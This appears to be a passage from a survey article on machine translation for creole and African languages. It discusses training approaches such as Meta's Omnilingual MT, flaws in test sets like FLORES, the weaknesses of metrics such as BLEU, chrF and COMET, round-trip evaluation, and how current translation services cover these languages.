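On Rajcoomar's test, ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored about 12 BLEU points lower than the trained Llama model when translating into Mauritian Creole but 3.5 points higher when translating from it into English. Comparing two systems in the same direction is safer than comparing one system's scores in two directions, because BLEU and chrF scores are not always comparable between output languages.

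Translation into English is easier partly because the model can use English context to predict words it doesn't recognize. The Haitian Creole sentence *Mwen te bwè dlo*, for example, means "I drank water." A model trained on plenty of French may connect *bwè* with *boire* ("drink") and *dlo* with *de l'eau* ("water"). Even if it recognizes only *bwè*, its English training makes "water" a likely word after "I drank". To write the Creole sentence, the model has to spell *bwè* correctly, put *te* before the verb and avoid mixing in French, none of which it can learn from English text.

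Models sometimes write in the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues saw this in every system they tested, so they combined most of their quality scores with a check by a language identifier.

Omnilingual MT, Meta's system for 1,600 languages, addresses the writing problem with two models. The first, OMT-LLaMA, is the adapted Llama 3 model with the longer token list. During its continued training, the team put the language's name before each monolingual document. The final training examples included small sets of careful translations, such as SMOL and MeDLEy. Linguists designed MeDLEy's 605 original passages to cover 61 grammatical functions, such as location, politeness and cause, so that even a small set would show how a language expresses each one.

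The team tested how much such small sets help in five African languages, including Wolof and Yoruba. MeDLEy alone raised an ordinary Llama model's chrF++ score for translation out of English from 10.1 to 22.4, and adding the two parts of SMOL raised it to 26.8. The same sets raised the score of the model from *No Language Left Behind* only from 29.0 to 31.6, probably because it had already trained on far more translations in these languages.

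The second model, OMT-NLLB, can translate from about 1,600 languages but into only about 250. It learns to generate text in a language partly from untranslated text. Its encoder, trained earlier, turns a sentence into a vector, and sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors in any language. In training, the decoder turns the vector of a Wolof sentence, for example, back into that sentence. An English sentence with the same meaning has nearly the same vector, so this training also helps with translation from English into Wolof.

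This exercise improved translation from English by an average of 5.2 chrF++ points across the 114 languages that got substantial amounts of such text, with gains in 105 of them. The average across all languages rose much less, which suggests that gains for some came partly at the expense of others. A single vector also loses some of the sentence's detail, so in the later stages of training the team let the decoder use the encoder's output for every token. These stages required translated text again.

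Both models are small. OMT-LLaMA comes in versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the team found that each translated at least as well on average as a general Llama model with 70 billion. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and an organization can install one on its own computers. The 1-billion version is furthest behind the larger two on the hardest languages.

A user can also improve a model's translations without retraining the model. In retrieval-augmented translation, software searches a database for existing translations of similar sentences and adds up to 80 of them to the request. This raised OMT-LLaMA's chrF++ score on single sentences by 2.3 points for language pairs with at least 30,000 examples in the database, but by only 0.5 points for pairs with fewer.

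When the team trained the model further on 20 of the hardest languages, its score for translating out of English rose from 24.1 to 28.9, but its score for translating into English fell from 29.9 to 29.0. The team suspected that the model had seen too much repeated English, because much of the training text paired the same English sentences with many languages.

### How French intrudes on Haitian Creole

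A related language with more text can help a model translate from a creole but interfere when the model translates into it. French and Creole share many words and letter sequences, but French is far more common in training text, so the model may give a French continuation the higher probability after a word that exists in both languages. Rajcoomar suspected that something similar happens between creoles, and that ChatGPT-4o had applied Haitian grammar to Mauritian because it was trained on more Haitian text, but did not test this explanation.

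*Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (Clervilsson and Guo, September 2026) found French interference in Haitian Creole, although it tested cultural knowledge, not translation. Native speakers wrote Creole sentences with a blank for a food, festival, author, place or other name, and four native speakers helped compile lists of suitable Haitian answers. If a sentence asked for the greatest Haitian poet, for instance, a Haitian writer would be suitable but Victor Hugo would not. The researchers used two models from the French company Mistral because most of the smaller models they tried first could write only a few coherent sentences in Creole.

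The models often gave Haitian places their French names. They also confused or misdescribed Haitian festivals. The larger model gave suitable answers less often than the medium one. Clervilsson and Guo translated some of the sentences into French and compared the medium model's answers about Haiti with its answers about France. The gap in France's favor was large for places but fairly small for food. For musical groups, the Creole answers were all Haitian, while the French ones sometimes included international acts such as the Korean band BTS.

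French also appeared in longer writing. When the researchers asked the medium model for stories in Creole, the first ones contained many French words and inconsistent spellings, and some read like the work of a French speaker who had just begun to learn Creole. The researchers got more natural text only after revising their instructions several times. In the later stories, characters with Haitian names tended to be hardworking, resilient and generous, often despite poverty. Characters with French names were more often reserved, thoughtful or methodical. The same model wrote the stories and picked out the adjectives, which may have exaggerated the pattern.

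The scores for place names partly reflect how the researchers counted. They counted only exact matches with their lists, so a real Haitian place could be marked wrong if the model used its French name. A translation system also has less freedom than a model filling in a blank, because the original sentence already names the place. It still has to choose the right form of the name, such as *Pòtoprens* for Port-au-Prince in Creole.

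## How translation quality is measured and where the measures fail

A BLEU or COMET score can be a much less reliable measure of translation quality in Fongbe than in French. Fongbe, one of the West African languages that enslaved people brought to Saint-Domingue, has about 2.3 million speakers today. Few of them learned to write it at school, the translations available for testing contain many mistakes, and the language model inside COMET had no Fongbe in its training text. Each of these problems can raise or lower a score without any change in the translation.

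### The FLORES test sentences

Researchers usually compare translation quality across languages with FLORES, a set of English sentences and their translations. Goyal, Gao and colleagues built the first large version at Facebook, now Meta, and describe it in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021). They took 3,001 sentences from 842 English articles, with a third each from Wikinews, the children's library Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. About half the sentences are about travel. Professional translators then put every sentence into 101 languages.

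When a test set contains the same English sentences translated into every language it covers, a researcher can test any pair of those languages, such as Spanish and Aymara, without paying for new translations. But the Hausa or Aymara text is then translated from English and covers subjects that English speakers chose.

The team forbade translators to use translation software, but copied machine output was still the main problem its automatic checks found. A reference copied from Google Translate would give Google's system an unfair advantage. The team therefore compared the translations with the output of commercial systems, and sent back a language's translations if more than 10 percent of the sentences looked copied. A separate company then graded the translations for errors, and each language needed a score of 90 out of 100. Forty-five languages needed retranslation, and the team left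 out several others that never reached 90. The later versions, FLORES-200 and FLORES+, cover more than 200 languages.

### What speakers found in the translations

In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to mark errors in the first 50 sentences of FLORES+ as minor, major or critical, following the original guidelines. Goyal and colleagues had not explained how they calculated their score, so Taguchi's team devised two of its own. One gives each sentence up to three points, depending on its worst error. The other, which is more lenient, deducts points for each error and divides by the number of words.

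| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

Each language had only one reader, so it is unclear how far another speaker would have agreed. Whether Twi passes the original threshold also depends on the formula. But the results for Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, are too poor to blame on a strict reader. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement, citing the need to balance the right to protest with the traffic building up. In the Jinghpaw version, the police tell people to move sideways and organize the houses blocking the way.

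Some of the problems came from the English source text. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing, and none for "spring", because the region doesn't have four seasons. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors. The reader objected most to the omission of an invisible character that keeps certain letters from joining. Writers differ on whether to use it, so a system can score lower for following the convention that a reader prefers.

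Taguchi and colleagues also found that a system could earn credit just by copying names from the English. This flaw is small, since the average BLEU score from copying was only 0.29, apparently out of 100. Their training experiment is more troubling. They further trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model from *No Language Left Behind* on about 38,000 sentences from Jinghpaw folktales and other stories. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English into Jinghpaw.

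| Test text | Original model | After training on stories |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Stories | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Dialogues from a language reader | 17.0 | 24.4 |

The gain on stories is unsurprising, since the test and training sentences came from the same collection. But the model also improved on the dialogues, which came from a different book. A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the model that translated dialogue better. Part of the fall on FLORES+ may still reflect worse translation, because training on folktales can make a model worse at translating news.

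Mistakes in other languages are less severe but still common. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers review the two public parts of the FLORES dataset. Developers use the first part (997 sentences) while building a system and usually report results on the second (1,012 sentences).

| Language | First part corrected | Second part corrected |
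|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | Not reported | 8.2% |

The reviewers suspected that software had produced many of the Hausa translations. Few matched Google Translate exactly, but several of the wrong word choices were the same, and an edited machine translation could have passed the original check for copying. The Hausa version also translated the organization name Planned Parenthood word for word, and a Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth implied that the baby was having the operation. For the Hausa sentences that needed correction, the team also scored the original versions against the corrected ones, as if the originals were a system's output. The original versions in the first part got a BLEU score of 72 out of 100, so the professional translators would have lost 28 points on these sentences.

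The Yoruba data has similar problems. According to *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a linguist who speaks Yoruba checked words from 57 percent of the set and found inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks.

### Spelling and word forms in BLEU and chrF

Even a perfect reference translation shows only one way to write a sentence. Suppose the Haitian Creole reference is *Mwen pa konnen poukisa li pa vini*, "I don't know why she didn't come." One system writes *poukisa* as three words, which is also an accepted spelling. Another leaves out the second *pa*, which reverses part of the meaning. In the table, the final period counts as a word, as it normally does in BLEU software.

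| Output | Meaning | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mwen pa konnen pou ki sa li pa vini.* | "I don't know why she didn't come." | 38 | 100 |
| *Mwen pa konnen poukisa li vini.* | "I don't know why she came." | 61 | 83 |

BLEU scores the wrong translation much higher because the split word in the correct one breaks up the matching word sequences. chrF normally ignores spaces, so it ranks the correct translation first, but it still gives the wrong one, which says she came, a generous 83. chrF would also deduct points from a correct sentence that used the short form *l* where the reference had *li*.

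Translations into languages with rich word formation lose points in a similar way. The Hausa word for "book" is *littafi* and the plural is *littattafai*. BLEU treats them as unrelated words, so it penalizes an error in number as heavily as a wrong noun. chrF gives credit for the shared letters. In isiZulu, a place name takes a prefix meaning "at" or "to", as in *e-Whitehall*. BLEU may give no credit for the word if a system chooses the right name but omits the prefix.

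BLEU also depends on how the software splits text into words. Burmese and Khmer don't put spaces between words, and finer splitting produces more matches and a higher score. To make scores more comparable, Goyal and colleagues split every language with one shared list of 256,000 tokens. For French and Hindi, the new scores ranked systems almost exactly as ordinary BLEU did, with a correlation of 0.99. For Tamil, the correlation was only 0.41, so the way text is split can change which Tamil system appears best.

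### COMET and sentence vectors in unfamiliar languages

COMET avoids some of these problems because it predicts a human rating instead of counting matching words. It bases the prediction on vectors that a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, produces from the source, the translation and the reference. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on text in 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe, and most of the human ratings used to train COMET are for larger languages. If the vectors capture little of a Fongbe sentence's meaning, COMET still produces a score, and the user can't tell from the score that there is a problem. LaBSE, which relies entirely on vectors, has the same weakness.

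*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared automatic scores with speakers' judgments. It tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on translation from English, using up to 10,000 sentences per language. Three speakers of each language then rated 50 sentences from the three strongest models on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the Fongbe results, with automatic scores from 2,500 sentences.

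| Model | BLEU | COMET | Speakers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.432 | Not rated |

COMET ranked the models in the reverse order of BLEU. It ranked Qwen first, although Qwen's output was so poor that the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate it, and ranked the speakers' clear favorite last. In Hausa, both COMET and BLEU ranked Claude first, but the speakers rated GPT-4o Mini higher, at 4.46 compared with 4.19 for Claude.

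The study reports perfect agreement between BLEU and the Fongbe speakers, but its figures show that they ranked Claude and GPT-4o Mini in opposite orders. The speakers' ratings of the two models differ by only 0.02, so neither order means much. The speakers rated only three models, which is enough to show that COMET failed badly on Fongbe, but not to show how reliable BLEU or chrF is.

The references were also poor, because they came from text that software had matched on the web. In a check of 50 pairs, the average quality was 2.94 out of 5, and about a third of the text was religious. One Fongbe reference was actually Chinese in Latin letters, and another was garbled characters. A good translation would score close to zero against either. Human judgments were also harder to get in Fongbe. The Fongbe raters scored their own reading 3.0 out of 5 and their writing 2.0, while the Hausa raters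 scored theirs 4.0 and 3.5.

Adjovi and colleagues recommend testing on at least 2,500 sentences, because rankings changed in smaller samples. Claude's BLEU score for Hausa was 2.84 on 1,000 sentences and 14.91 on 10,000. Such a large difference is hard to explain by chance and may come from a technical fault in the smaller run. The 2,500 figure is therefore a rough guide at best, particularly for tests with cleaner references.

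The researchers also found that the vectors for different sentences in the same language had an average similarity above 0.99 in both Hausa and Fongbe, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This would explain why BERTScore, which is also based on XLM-RoBERTa, barely separated good models from bad ones. But the study gives no figure for English or French, so the problem may not be specific to smaller languages.

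### Scores built for African languages

One remedy is to train a metric on ratings from the languages concerned. For *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 ratings of translated news in 13 African languages, including Twi, Wolof and Ewe, a relative of Fongbe. Two native speakers per language marked errors in the output of up to six systems and rated from 0 to 100 how much meaning survived. The resulting metric, also called SSA-COMET, matched human ratings better than an earlier African version of COMET and was competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large language models tested as graders.

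The two raters' rankings of the same 300 translations had a correlation of 0.77 in Twi but only 0.11 in isiZulu, so the team kept isiZulu out of the test. It also removed translations with very high ratings but very low chrF scores, and those with the reverse. This probably removed careless ratings, but it may also have removed good translations worded differently from the reference, where a trained score should be most useful.

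SSA-COMET can also reward fluent text that isn't a proper translation. Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) used it in *AfriScience-MT* to test translations of science summaries in six African languages. After further training, a small model called Tiny Aya Global had the highest average SSA-COMET score of the general language models they trained, 64.9, but its chrF for translation into English was well below that of similar models. The team suspected that its output was fluent but had strayed from the source or the target language, so they used a model with an average of 57.9 as their point of comparison instead.

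### Translating a text out and back

Round-trip translation needs no reference translation in the low-resource language. A model translates an English text into, say, Creole and then back into English, and a judge compares the two English versions. If the dose in a medical instruction has changed or a warning is missing, at least one of the two translations introduced an error. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, point out that the judge can be a language model good at English, even if it is no better at Creole than the model under test. Their judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The pass mark is 80, so a single critical error fails a text.

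The main weakness of round-trip translation is that a model may be able to recover the original meaning from its own bad translation. Suppose it translates "I drank water" into Haitian Creole as *Mwen te boire dlo*, using the French verb *boire* instead of the Creole *bwè*. Because the model knows French, it translates the sentence back correctly and gets a perfect score, but a Haitian who doesn't speak French may not understand it. Words left in English also come back unchanged, and rude or stilted phrasing can disappear when the model translates the text back.

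Using a different model to translate back helps, because the second model is less likely to share the first one's invented words and odd spellings. This is only a partial fix, since the second model can probably translate French too. A return model that is weak in Creole creates the opposite problem by mistranslating good sentences. A tester can estimate how often this happens and how much it matters by having the return model translate Creole written by people and checking how much meaning is lost.

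The main test by Skorobogat and colleagues translates each English text through four languages in turn, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and then back into English. A mistake could come from any of these languages, so the result doesn't measure translation quality for Hausa alone. The researchers tried to answer the traditional objections to this method with a separate test of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone, which ranked models in much the same order. But both tests score only the final English, so their agreement can't show that the intermediate translations were good. Scores on the main test correlated strongly with users' preferences (0.94), but that figure covers only six models and seven large languages, including French and Chinese.

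### Meta's human ratings in 161 directions

Meta's newer test set, BOUQuET, avoids some of the faults of FLORES. Alastruey and colleagues had linguists write the original passages in eight languages other than English, including Egyptian Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. The passages are whole paragraphs, with notes on context and formality, and translators could work from whichever version they knew best. Translation companies that relied only on English delivered worse work and left much of it undone. By early 2026, BOUQuET covered 275 languages. For well over a thousand other languages, the team had only the Gospel of John, which most models have probably seen in training.

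The team then collected Met-BOUQuET, a set of human ratings of machine translations of these passages. Three raters judge each sentence on the five-point scale for meaning, and the middle rating becomes the sentence's score. Raters also give a lower rating if the level of formality is wrong or the sentence doesn't fit its paragraph. Paragraph scores use the harmonic mean of the sentence scores, which gives more weight to bad sentences. Sentence scores of 5, 5 and 1 give a paragraph score of 2.1, compared with an ordinary average of 3.7.

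In a trial on 14 language directions, raters agreed more closely under these rules than under two alternatives. Agreement averaged 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for the older version of the five-point scale. Some of this agreement may come from the quality checks, since the team sent work back when too many ratings differed by two points or more.

Met-BOUQuET covers 161 translation directions, 118 of them without English. About 30 percent of the ratings are very low and about 30 percent very high. The team dropped several directions after more than 80 percent of the first batch got the lowest rating; otherwise, the share of very low ratings would have been larger.

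Researchers can use the ratings to check automatic scores for each type of language. The table shows the average correlation between the best version of each score and human ratings of individual sentences. "Large" languages have at least 50 million sentence pairs, and all others are "small". SONAR compares sentence vectors, as LaBSE does, and xCOMET is a later version of COMET.

| Score | Large to large | Small to large | Large to small | Small to small |
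|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| chrF++ | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| SONAR | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

xCOMET is far better than chrF++ between large languages but no better between small ones. Meta's own BLASER 3 does best throughout, though it had an advantage because its training included other ratings from the same collection. No score is a safe guide to a single sentence. When a system translated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers as one about tomatoes, the automatic scores hardly suffered, because every other word was right. Many scores also miss output in the wrong language, and the team's check with a language identifier improved most of the trained scores.

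### What a trustworthy test of one language needs

A hospital that wants to test machine translation of discharge instructions into Haitian Creole should use its own instructions as the test material, not travel articles. It should keep them off the web so that no model can train on them. If patients will also write back, it needs a separate test from Creole into English. Translators should write the reference translations from scratch in the official spelling, and another Creole speaker should check them. A second reference with different wording would reduce the penalty for legitimate variation.

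Several people who read Creole comfortably should then rate the output without knowing which system produced it. Some sentences should go to every rater, to show how much the raters agree. They should record dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose, separately from awkward phrasing.

The number of sentences to check depends on how rare an error the hospital wants to rule out. If raters find no dangerous errors in 50 randomly chosen sentences, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they find none in 300, the upper limit is about 1 percent. The hospital can then check whether chrF or a trained score ranks those sentences as the raters did. If it does, the score can help detect problems when the supplier updates the system, but speakers still need to read a new sample.

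## How large the differences between languages are now

Software now translates far more languages than it translates well. In April 2026, Google Translate covered almost 250 languages (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). It can translate any of them into any other, which makes more than 60,000 pairs. More than a billion people use Google to translate about a trillion words each month.

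Yao also writes that the service supports 95 percent of the world's population. This is a claim about coverage, so a Wolof speaker and a French speaker count equally, even if the quality of their translations differs. Yao doesn't explain how Google counted people, so the figure may also include those who speak a supported language but whose first language is missing. The service's 250 languages are less than 4 percent of the world's total.

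### Creole languages on offer

Much of this coverage is recent. In June 2024 Google added 110 languages, which have about 614 million speakers in total. Haitian Creole was already available, and *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (Caswell, 2024) lists three more creoles among the additions: Tok Pisin, Mauritian Creole and Seychellois Creole. About a quarter of the new languages come from Africa, including Wolof, Fongbe and Kikongo.

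Caswell says the language model PaLM 2 made it easier to add languages, such as the French-based creoles, that are closely related to ones Google already supported. In 2022 Google announced a plan to build AI models for the 1,000 most spoken languages. Four years later, Translate offers about a quarter of that number.

Some speakers of a language on the list may still be poorly served. Many languages have no single standard form, so Google favors the most common variety. Its Romani output is closest to Southern Vlax, which is common online, but mixes in features of other dialects found across Europe.

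Other companies have been slower to add Haitian Creole. RWS, a British translation company, announced it as a new language in its Language Weaver software along with models released between November 2024 and March 2025. The other new language was Punjabi, which has more than 100 million speakers, so commercial support can come late even for a very widely spoken language.

### Google's newer and older models

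Google Translate does not offer its best translation in every language it supports. In December 2025, Google began using its Gemini models to improve text translation, especially of idioms and slang. The upgrade started in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Google's examples were Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German, all very widely spoken. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* dates the launch to 12 December and says Google planned to add more languages.

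It is unclear how far the text upgrade has spread since then. Yao's April 2026 post mentions Gemini's help with idioms and slang but does not say which languages benefit. Live speech translation, a separate feature, covered more than 70 languages at the December launch. *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* (Kapur, 2026) gave the same figure in September.

The translation service that Google sells to businesses has a similar division. In early 2025, Google Cloud's *Translate text* described a newer model, powered by Gemini, as its highest-quality option and listed 19 supported languages. An older neural model supported 189, and Google rated its quality as medium to high depending on the language pair. The shorter list included Dutch, Korean and Ukrainian, but no creole and no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Google extended the newer model to more languages that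 May, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes*. While such a division lasts, a service can support both Spanish and Haitian Creole but give their speakers translations from different generations of software.

### Translating from a language and into it

Meta's Omnilingual MT, from March 2026, covers more languages than any other system researchers have tested. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that it raised the number of languages that models understand well enough from about 200 to more than 400. They also report "non-trivial" performance for many more.

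| Level of performance | Languages | Share of about 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Understands sufficiently well | Over 400 | 6% |
| Some usable signal when translating into the language | About 1,200 | 17% |
| Some usable signal when translating from the language | 1,600 | 23% |

"Non-trivial" is a low standard. A system could meet it with translations that convey the subject of a message but get important details wrong. The team also says its models are close to solving the "understanding" part of translation for all 1,600 languages, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate of just over 400.

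The two directions of translation help different people. A system that translates only from Wolof lets a doctor in Paris read a patient's message, but the patient can't read the reply. Someone who speaks only a small language depends mainly on translation into that language, which models do worse than translation out of it.

Alastruey and colleagues tested translation of Bible text from English into 1,560 languages. Many existing models could interpret languages with little support, but when translating into them, they often produced text that did not even remotely resemble the correct translation. Omnilingual MT could write coherent text in many more of these languages. Most of these counts are based on scripture, so they are weak evidence of how well the models translate news, letters or medical advice.

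### A test with five translations in a row

The round-trip benchmark that Skorobogat and colleagues published in April 2026 covers fewer languages in more detail. It has 200 English texts, including academic abstracts, informal messages and passages that depend on politeness or implied meaning. Its African sequence translates the texts through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and then back into English, and its South American sequence does the same through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

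Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scores the translations, and a score of 80 or higher counts as fit for use. The table gives average scores and the share of passages that reached 80. The best other model differs from row to row.

| Sequences | Gemini 3 Flash, average | Best other model, average | Gemini 3 Flash, passed | Best other model, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with high-resource languages | 91.0 | 88.9 | 97.0% | 89.8% |
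| Three with medium-resource languages | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| African | 84.4 | 74.8 | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| South American | 66.4 | 28.9 | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| African and South American together | 75.4 | 43.7 | 59.2% | 32.0% |

The combined score of 75.4 covers two regions with very different results. Gemini 3 Flash averaged well below the pass mark on the South American sequence and above it on the African one, where more than a fifth of the passages still failed.

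Because errors accumulate over five translations, Gemini probably does better on a single step than these results suggest. If every step had the same chance of keeping a passage usable, a final pass rate of 40 percent would mean about 83 percent per step. But the steps are not equally hard, and those involving Quechua and Guarani probably introduce most of the errors, since models handle Spanish and Portuguese well.

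The gap between Gemini and its rivals also depends on the scoring method. A passage with several critical errors can score below zero, so a few very bad translations can greatly reduce an average. When the researchers asked the judge for an overall score from 0 to 100 instead, Gemini got 79.4 on the two low-resource sequences and the next model got 64.4. Gemini still came first, but its 15-point lead was less than half the original gap.

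Gemini 3 Flash was also the only model in the test that users cannot download and run themselves. The others included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma family, but no commercial model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its lead may therefore reflect a difference between commercial and downloadable models as much as a strength specific to Gemini.

Everyday language was harder to translate than formal writing. Averaged over all models and sequences, 30.8 percent of informal passages passed, compared with 48.8 percent of scientific abstracts and 61.5 percent of passages that tested basic logical meaning. On the low-resource sequences, letting a model reason before translating raised DeepSeek's pass rate from 1.0 to 7.2 percent but lowered Gemma 4's from 32.0 to 27.2 percent.

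### Human ratings of TranslateGemma

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) reports human translators' ratings for a smaller set of languages. TranslateGemma is a version of the downloadable Gemma 3 model that Google trained further on translation. The translators marked errors in translated news, literature and social media posts. Each error added to the score, so lower is better. The table shows seven of the ten language pairs, for the versions with 27 billion parameters.

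| From English into | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |

The extra training helped Marathi, a large language of western India, more than it helped Italian or Korean, and it didn't help German. The difference between Swahili and German fell from 3.0 points to 1.9. Training made one pair worse, raising Japanese to English from 11.6 to 13.4, mainly because of mistranslated names. Comparisons between languages are only rough because different people rated them and some raters are stricter, so Swahili's better score than Chinese probably doesn't mean that the model translates better into Swahili.

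The automatic scores cover 55 language pairs and three model sizes. They come from MetricX, a trained metric that rates translations from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

| From English into | 27 billion parameters | 12 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1.93 |
| Bengali | 1.88 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 4.45 | 5.36 | 10.65 |
| Icelandic | 5.69 | 7.93 | 15.54 |
| Zulu | 6.99 | 10.73 | 18.29 |

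Zulu had the worst score of all 55 pairs at every model size from 12 billion parameters up, and the smallest model was close to useless for Zulu. Going from the largest model to the smallest worsened the German score by less than 1 point and the Zulu score by more than 11. Small models are most useful to people with cheap phones or poor internet connections, but using one reduces translation quality much more for a speaker of Zulu or Swahili than for a German speaker.

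The poor result for Icelandic is surprising because Iceland is a rich country that has spent public money on language technology. Bengali, with hundreds of millions of speakers and a history of British rule, did much better. MetricX is an imperfect way to compare languages, and Google also used a version of it as a reward during training, so the scores may overstate TranslateGemma's quality. But in both Icelandic and Zulu, the smallest model's error score is more than two and a half times the largest model's, and a difference within one language is harder to attribute to the metric.

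Google used Gemini to create training text for 30 extra languages, including Haitian Creole, Maltese and Basque. Neither test included any of these three, so the extra training shows that Google intended to support them, but not how well the model translates them.

### African languages in the readiness report

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) assesses which African languages have enough support for researchers to include them in tests of AI safety. It combines earlier results with some new ones. One source is AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages, including translation into them from English or French.

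| Model | Translation into African languages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.3 |
| Llama 4 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1 |

Some other tasks showed much smaller gaps between English and the African languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.9 in the African languages and 86.8 in English when sorting texts by topic. In translation, its English comparison score was 73.1, more than 23 points above its African average. This contrast fits the difference between reading and writing in Omnilingual MT, since a model can recognize the topic of a Hausa article without being able to write one. But the gap in mathematics was about 25 points, so writing is not the only weakness. Newer models weren't always better either, as Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 of the same size.

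The same report compares world regions on the FLORES sentences, and Africa has the lowest scores with all three models tested. The best model averaged 46.2 chrF++ for African languages and 66.2 for western, northern and southern European languages in the easier direction, apparently into English. Scores in that direction are easier to compare because the output is always English. In the other direction, the averages were 32.0 and 56.9.

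These averages combine very different languages. Swahili had the best translation scores in AfroBench-Lite by a clear margin, while Wolof and Yoruba scored poorly. Faulty reference translations may account for part of Yoruba's low score. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o reliably answered Swahili questions in Swahili, but often answered in English when the question was in Fongbe, Oromo, Tigrinya or Bambara.

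The report sorts languages into four groups by amount of web text, translation scores, number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy.

| Group | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Zulu, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Twi, Xhosa, Tsonga |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Fongbe, Kabuverdianu |
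| Foundational support needed | All others in Africa | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Fully ready" means that a language is ready for researchers to build safety tests, even if its machine translation is poor. Zulu is in this group despite its poor scores in TranslateGemma. Nigerian Pidgin isn't in the FLORES set that the researchers used to rank the other languages, but it is in the group because it has many speakers and is close to English. Speakers who answered the report's questionnaire named Google Translate as their most common tool but often questioned how well it worked.

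The models in this report date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores probably understate what the best systems can do now. In August, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (*TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, 2026) tested newer downloadable models on 19 sub-Saharan languages and still found them weak. They then trained their own small models, mostly on text produced by Meta's 2022 translation model. One with 0.8 billion parameters outperformed TranslateGemma, which has 27 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 122 billion.

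Part of that lead may come from how it was measured, because the team used SSA-COMET, the score for African languages, both to choose its training text and to compare the finished models. In one experiment, choosing text with a combination of three such scores improved the SSA-COMET result by 4.3 percent over random selection, but chrF++ by only 0.7 percent. Even so, the lead suggests that large general models are weak in these languages partly because of what their developers chose to train them on.

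### Which languages have caught up

Comparing two generations of the same model shows which differences between languages are shrinking. The table gives the share of passages that passed Skorobogat and colleagues' test.

| Model | Three high-resource sequences | African | South American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 78.5% | 40.0% |

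The best model tested now translates the languages in the medium-resource sequences nearly as well as the largest languages. These medium-resource languages include Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Punjabi, Vietnamese and Tagalog, all from countries that were once colonies, along with Icelandic and Lithuanian. Downloadable models are less consistent. Gemma 4 passed 90.0 percent of passages on the South Asian sequence but only 61.5 percent on the northern European one, while a version of Qwen3.5 did better on the northern European languages.

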